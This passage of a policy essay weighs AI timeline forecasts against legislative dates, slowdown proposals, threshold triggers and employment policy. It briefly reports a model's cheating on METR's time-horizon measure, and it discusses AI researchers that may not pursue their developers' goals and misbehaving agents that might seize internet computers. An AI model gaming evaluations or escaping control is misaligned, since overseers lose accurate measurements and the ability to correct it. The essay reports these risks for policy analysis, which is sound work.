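But laboratory staff are likely to be biased towards short timelines. Many joined because they believed that powerful AI was near. They often own shares that would be worth more if investors agreed, and they work among people who think the same. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, suspects this kind of bias in a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Even when asked to assume rapid AI progress, only people in the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year. Klement attributes this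 partly to "talking your own book". They might also know more, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Outside experts also have incentives, which may push their forecasts later. Predicting upheaval by 2050 is safer for a professor's reputation than predicting it by 2028, because she may have retired before anyone can tell whether she was wrong. People whose skills AI would devalue have a reason to doubt that it can do their jobs. Selection can bias surveys in the other direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

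*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts are still for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predict.

Some of the disagreement between researchers and the AI Futures Project is about when AI will start doing research, not what happens next. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly right. If someone with that view became convinced that AI was about to take over most AI research, they would have to make their forecasts much earlier.

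### What interest rates imply

Bond investors have much more money at stake than people answering a survey. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, reveal what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Lenders can then charge more, so long-term real rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. The economists judged rates at the time too low for that, and concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

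The textbook relationship behind the argument is

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If γ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the real rate rises by eight percentage points.

Rates should rise much less if investors think transformative AI is merely possible. Suppose they think there is a probability p that, within T years, AI will make people so rich, or kill so many, that a bond's repayment will be worth almost nothing to them. A bond maturing in T years then loses a share p of its value, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − p) / T. A 20% chance within 30 years adds only 0.7 percentage points, a 50% chance within 30 years adds 2.3, and a 50% chance within ten years adds 6.9. Bond prices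 can therefore show quite clearly whether investors share the shortest timelines, but the effect of a 20% chance within 30 years would be hard to distinguish from that of government borrowing or a data-centre construction boom.

The main objection is that interest rates reflect only what investors believe, and most investors may have given transformative AI little thought. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that anyone who knows better could profit by betting on higher rates. But the bet pays only once other investors change their minds, which could take years, and someone who expects extinction would have little time to spend the profit.

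Expecting AI to replace them could also make some people save more. If the accountant thought AI would take her job in five years, she would probably save as much as she could while she still had a salary. If enough workers who expected short timelines did the same, interest rates would fall.

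## How uncertainty about dates affects policy choices

Governments can't wait for forecasters to agree, because most measures take years to put into effect. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, for example, but its main duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes legislators as slow. A government deciding whether to start on a measure needs two things that a median forecast doesn't provide: the probability that AI will be able to replace remote workers before the measure takes effect, and an estimate of the harm from acting too early or too late.

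### What a two-year measure is worth

Suppose a government is considering an inspectorate for AI companies that would take two years to set up and cost $1 billion a year to run. It prevents $100 billion of harm if it is running when AI becomes able to do nearly all remote work, and none otherwise. These figures and the two forecasts in the table are invented.

| Chance that AI arrives within | Short timelines | Long timelines |
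|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12% | 0.5% |
| 2 years | 50% | 3% |
| 3 years | 65% | 5% |
| 10 years | 90% | 25% |
| 20 years | 95% | 50% |

If the government starts now instead of a year from now, the inspectorate opens after two years instead of three. The earlier start therefore helps only if AI arrives during the third year. Its expected value is

gain = [F(d + 1) − F(d)] × H − c

where F(t) is the chance that AI arrives within t years, d is how many years the measure takes to set up, H is the harm it prevents and c is the cost of running it for the extra year. With short timelines, the gain is 15% of $100 billion minus $1 billion, or $14 billion. With long timelines, it is 2% of $100 billion minus $1 billion, or $1 billion. Both forecasters should want to start now, although their medians are 18 years apart. If the inspectorate cost $3 billion a year, the one with long timelines should prefer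 to wait.

Someone else might also have a 20-year median but give AI only a 0.2% chance of arriving in the third year. She would expect to lose $800 million by starting now, so two people with the same median can reach opposite decisions.

A government that doesn't know which forecast to believe can take a weighted average. If it gives the short-timeline forecast a weight of 20% and the long-timeline forecast 80%, the chance that AI able to replace remote workers arrives in the third year is 4.6%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the short-timeline forecast. The best policy can therefore depend on a forecast that the government thinks is probably wrong.

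But short timelines don't strengthen the case for every measure. CFG argues that short timelines make current policy decisions disproportionately important, which is most true of decisions that take effect quickly. In the example, the inspectorate has a 50% chance of opening too late if timelines are short. Suppose a cruder version takes six months to set up and prevents 70% of the harm. Ignoring running costs, the cruder version prevents an expected $62 billion of harm on the short forecast, compared with $50 billion for the full version. On the long forecast, the full version prevents an expected $97 billion, compared with $70 billion for the cruder one.

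Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, and also bad if it fails when AI takes longer. A government could avoid both problems by adopting a crude version of a policy now and developing the full version while the crude one is in force.

### Laws that already have dates

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened the portal where large AI developers must register. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For instance, these developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

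Illinois has a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. The audits are due from 2028. A European Union law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas like hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like medical devices.

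The next table compares these dates with three of the forecasts described earlier: the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, Erdil's 20% chance that a feedback loop produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the chance of about 20% of AGI by 2039 implied by the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Rule | Start | Chance that AI comes first: AI Futures Project | Erdil | Expert panel |
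|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Close to zero | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| EU duties for hiring, credit and similar uses | 2 December 2027 | Slightly below 35–65% | Below 20% | A few per cent at most |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | 35–65% or more | Below 20% | A few per cent at most |
| EU duties for regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Above 35–65% | Below 20% | A few per cent at most |

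These are the chances that AI becomes *able* to do the work. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and the panel's median for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2050. On either view, all four rules should be in force many years before AI has taken over most remote jobs, and the EU's delay matters little. But on the AI Futures Project's view, the delay moved the first set of duties from before the most dangerous period to the middle of it.

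A law can also take effect in time but do little. None of these rules was written to stop a company from training an AI that could automate research. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 13 minutes. The act's most relevant provision may be the one on summaries of internal risks, because a company would probably use a Superhuman AI Researcher itself for some time before selling it.

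The dates in state laws could still change. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but as of 29 November 2026 no federal statute had overridden them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. The RAISE Act's start date therefore looks secure, but a federal law could still change the Illinois audits before they begin.

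### Slowing the frontier

The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to pause, or at least slow down a lot, and governments to follow with an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher that reliably pursues the goals the companies intend, and that letting an unreliable one design its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system.

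In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing AI development without halting training. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes current models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts.

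At the end of November, Amodei urged Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to develop new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days. If companies wait 90 days with each generation of models, delaying progress by a year takes about four generations, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies can keep using their older models in the meantime.

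Legislators can adopt a fixed waiting period without choosing a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, because the rule slows fast progress much more than slow progress. If a new generation of AI takes a year to develop, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to that. If a feedback loop has cut development to one month, the same wait makes each generation take four months.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These short leads are also the best argument against slowing down alone, because after a few such delays a careful company would fall behind and a less careful one would have the most advanced models.

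A slowdown has to cover most of the leading companies, and eventually China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that America's lead is larger than Amodei says. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

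Some politicians think a slower pace is not enough. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If the danger were distant or manageable, a ban would sacrifice far more than a short delay would. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a ban might prevent those cures.

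### Acting when AI reaches a threshold

Governments could instead prepare restrictions now and impose them only if AI reaches a stated level of ability. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei's November proposals include a version of this, in which companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

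This approach avoids most of the cost of acting too early. If the government in the example did nearly all of its two years of preparation in advance, it would need only two months' warning to open the inspectorate. It would still pay for the preparation, but could put off the running costs until the inspectorate was needed.

The warning would have to be clear enough to act on, though. A rule that took effect at a time horizon of 24 hours might have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Cotra and Anthropic have disagreed about whether the company has passed its own threshold for dramatically faster research.

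Mother Jones reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. If a law required companies to act once their research had doubled in speed, Anthropic might have to stop while OpenAI carried on. That could be right if Anthropic's research had really sped up more, but it could also reward the company with the less sensitive test.

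The companies also control most of the evidence. Six METR staff now have what Anthropic calls "employee-like" access, but the company grants it voluntarily and can keep their findings from the public. During METR's study, Anthropic offered a job to one of its authors, who declined. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must step aside. Anthropic compares these evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks.

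### Building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify extreme measures. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of harm, for example through better cyberdefence, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

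The AI Futures Project's record somewhat supports this caution. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines hadn't changed much since their previous update. By November, they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A government that followed each revision might have relaxed its rules in January and tightened them again ten months later.

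Resilience is useful on any forecast, but much of it takes years to build. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving agents could take over a large part of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a five-year programme to replace insecure software would finish after the first attack. On the shortest forecasts, policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence might also get it only after the harm is done.

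Governments can combine resilience with restrictions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from Anthropic that includes both compulsory tests for the most capable models and investment in society's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei mainly over limits on development itself, because if they are right that change will be slow, those limits would do harm for many years before there was anything for them to prevent.

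### Leaving development unrestrained

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown because it sees AI as a contest with China and thinks regulation would make the United States lose its lead. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. In February the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI safety bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But the administration supports some voluntary oversight, and its September accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

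The administration's position can make sense with either long or short timelines. If transformative AI is decades away, early rules slow a useful industry and prevent little harm. If it is a year away, being first might matter more than anything else a government does. Supporters can therefore hold this position without knowing the date, but they must assume that whoever builds transformative AI first could control it.

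That assumption is the weakest part of their case. If the AI doesn't do what its developers want, building it first brings the danger sooner. A lead is also worth less if a rival can copy the work, and Lifland and colleagues expect that China probably could. The administration has weakened its own case by approving the sale of advanced chips to China. Licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) show approvals for nearly 880,000 chips by May, although none had shipped by then.

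In January 2027 Democrats take control of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will probably pass stricter bills through the House. But they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so without Republican support a law that Trump opposes would have to wait until his term ends in January 2029, after all the dates in the second table. AI that can do all white-collar work will probably also arrive before then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

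A long federal freeze on state AI laws would carry a similar risk. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state AI regulation, saying at a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such a freeze would be an inconvenience if timelines are long, but if they are short, it might cover the whole period in which state laws could have helped.

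### Employment policy

Policies for displaced workers depend on when employers replace people, which could be years after AI becomes able to do the work. Astral Codex Ten predicts that superhuman AI will arrive before roughly human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If so, governments may have to make their most urgent decisions about AI development while unemployment is still low, long before their most expensive decisions about income support.

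The same writer gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance that, if so, it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years. Together, these forecasts imply about a 12% chance that AI reaches that level by 2027 and does half of those jobs by 2037. They give little information about the first year or two, when a finance ministry would have to find the money. They therefore don't support the conclusion of an Astral Codex Ten reader, who replied that the writer should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028.

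Anthropic's economic proposals include wage insurance, tax incentives, capital accounts and a larger safety net, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026). *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) lists better tracking of the labour market, then incentives to keep people in work, then long-term income support. This order makes sense when the date is unknown, because the early steps are cheap and help show whether the later ones are necessary.

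These policies suit different stages of automation. When people lose a job and take a lower-paid one, wage insurance covers part of the difference. If the accountant earned $80,000 and could find only a $50,000 job, insurance covering half the loss would pay her $15,000 a year. This works well if AI eliminates some occupations while others are still hiring. It doesn't help someone who can't find a job, so long-term income support would become more important as automation spread.

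Whether retraining is worthwhile depends even more on the date. Suppose the accountant starts a two-year course in January 2027 that costs her $60,000 in fees and lost earnings, and qualifies her for a job paying $15,000 a year more than she could otherwise earn. She breaks even only if that job lasts until January 2033. If full automation comes around 2040, as Erdil expects, another remote occupation could still be a good choice. If the AI Futures Project is right, a remote occupation would be risky, and a course in nursing or electrical work would be safer. Robots could do those jobs too, but probably later.

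Governments that rely heavily on taxing wages would also have to change their taxes if AI replaced many workers. Work that Americans could do at home earns up to 46% of US wages. If AI took over a quarter of that work and the people who had done it found no other jobs, total wages would fall by up to 11.5%. A tax on AI services introduced before AI replaced many workers would raise little money at first and might discourage useful tools. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing a tax whose rate rises automatically as labour's share of national income falls.

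Triggers should work better for employment than for dangerous AI, because governments already collect employment data, the harm builds up over months, and governments can partly correct a late response by paying people afterwards. The trigger shouldn't require proof that AI caused the job losses, because economists still disagree about what caused the decline in hiring young people since 2022. A programme could instead extend benefits whenever unemployment in an occupation passes a fixed level, so that workers wouldn't have to wait for economists to agree.

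### When a forecast changes the outcome

The AI Futures Project estimates its dates by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but it publishes them partly to persuade people to slow it. Amodei announced Anthropic's waiting period less than four weeks after METR's study appeared. He had already called for a slower pace in September, so it is hard to tell how much the study influenced him.

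If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in March 2028, after several companies have each delayed a model by two months, the forecasters could say that it would have come in 2027 without the delays, and their critics could say that the forecast was wrong. Nobody could check what would have happened without the delays. The forecast's condition of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" is also vague, because it doesn't specify whether a six-week delay at one company counts.

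Ignoring every forecast that a slowdown interrupts can still make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Imagine 100 forecasts, each giving a 60% chance that a certain AI will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so without any slowdown the AI would arrive in 60 cases. But governments are more likely to act when the signs of danger are strong, and they slow development in 40 of those 60 cases and in only 10 of the other 40. That leaves 50 cases without a slowdown, and the AI arrives in 20 of them, which is 40% instead of the forecast 60%.

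Forecasts can also make AI arrive sooner. If investors believe that transformative AI is a year away, they may put more money into it, and politicians who see a race may remove restrictions. A forecaster who wants to predict what will happen has to allow for such reactions to forecasts. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog says he includes his estimate of the chance of a pause when he makes paid forecasts of labour automation for Metaculus.

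Forecasters could make later disputes easier to settle by giving two probabilities, one that assumes no slowdown and one that doesn't. It would also help to define in advance how long a delay must last, and at how many companies, to count as a slowdown. Forecasters could also predict measurements due within a few months, such as METR's next estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. A new law would have less time to affect those results, so they would be a fairer test of the forecaster's model than the final date.
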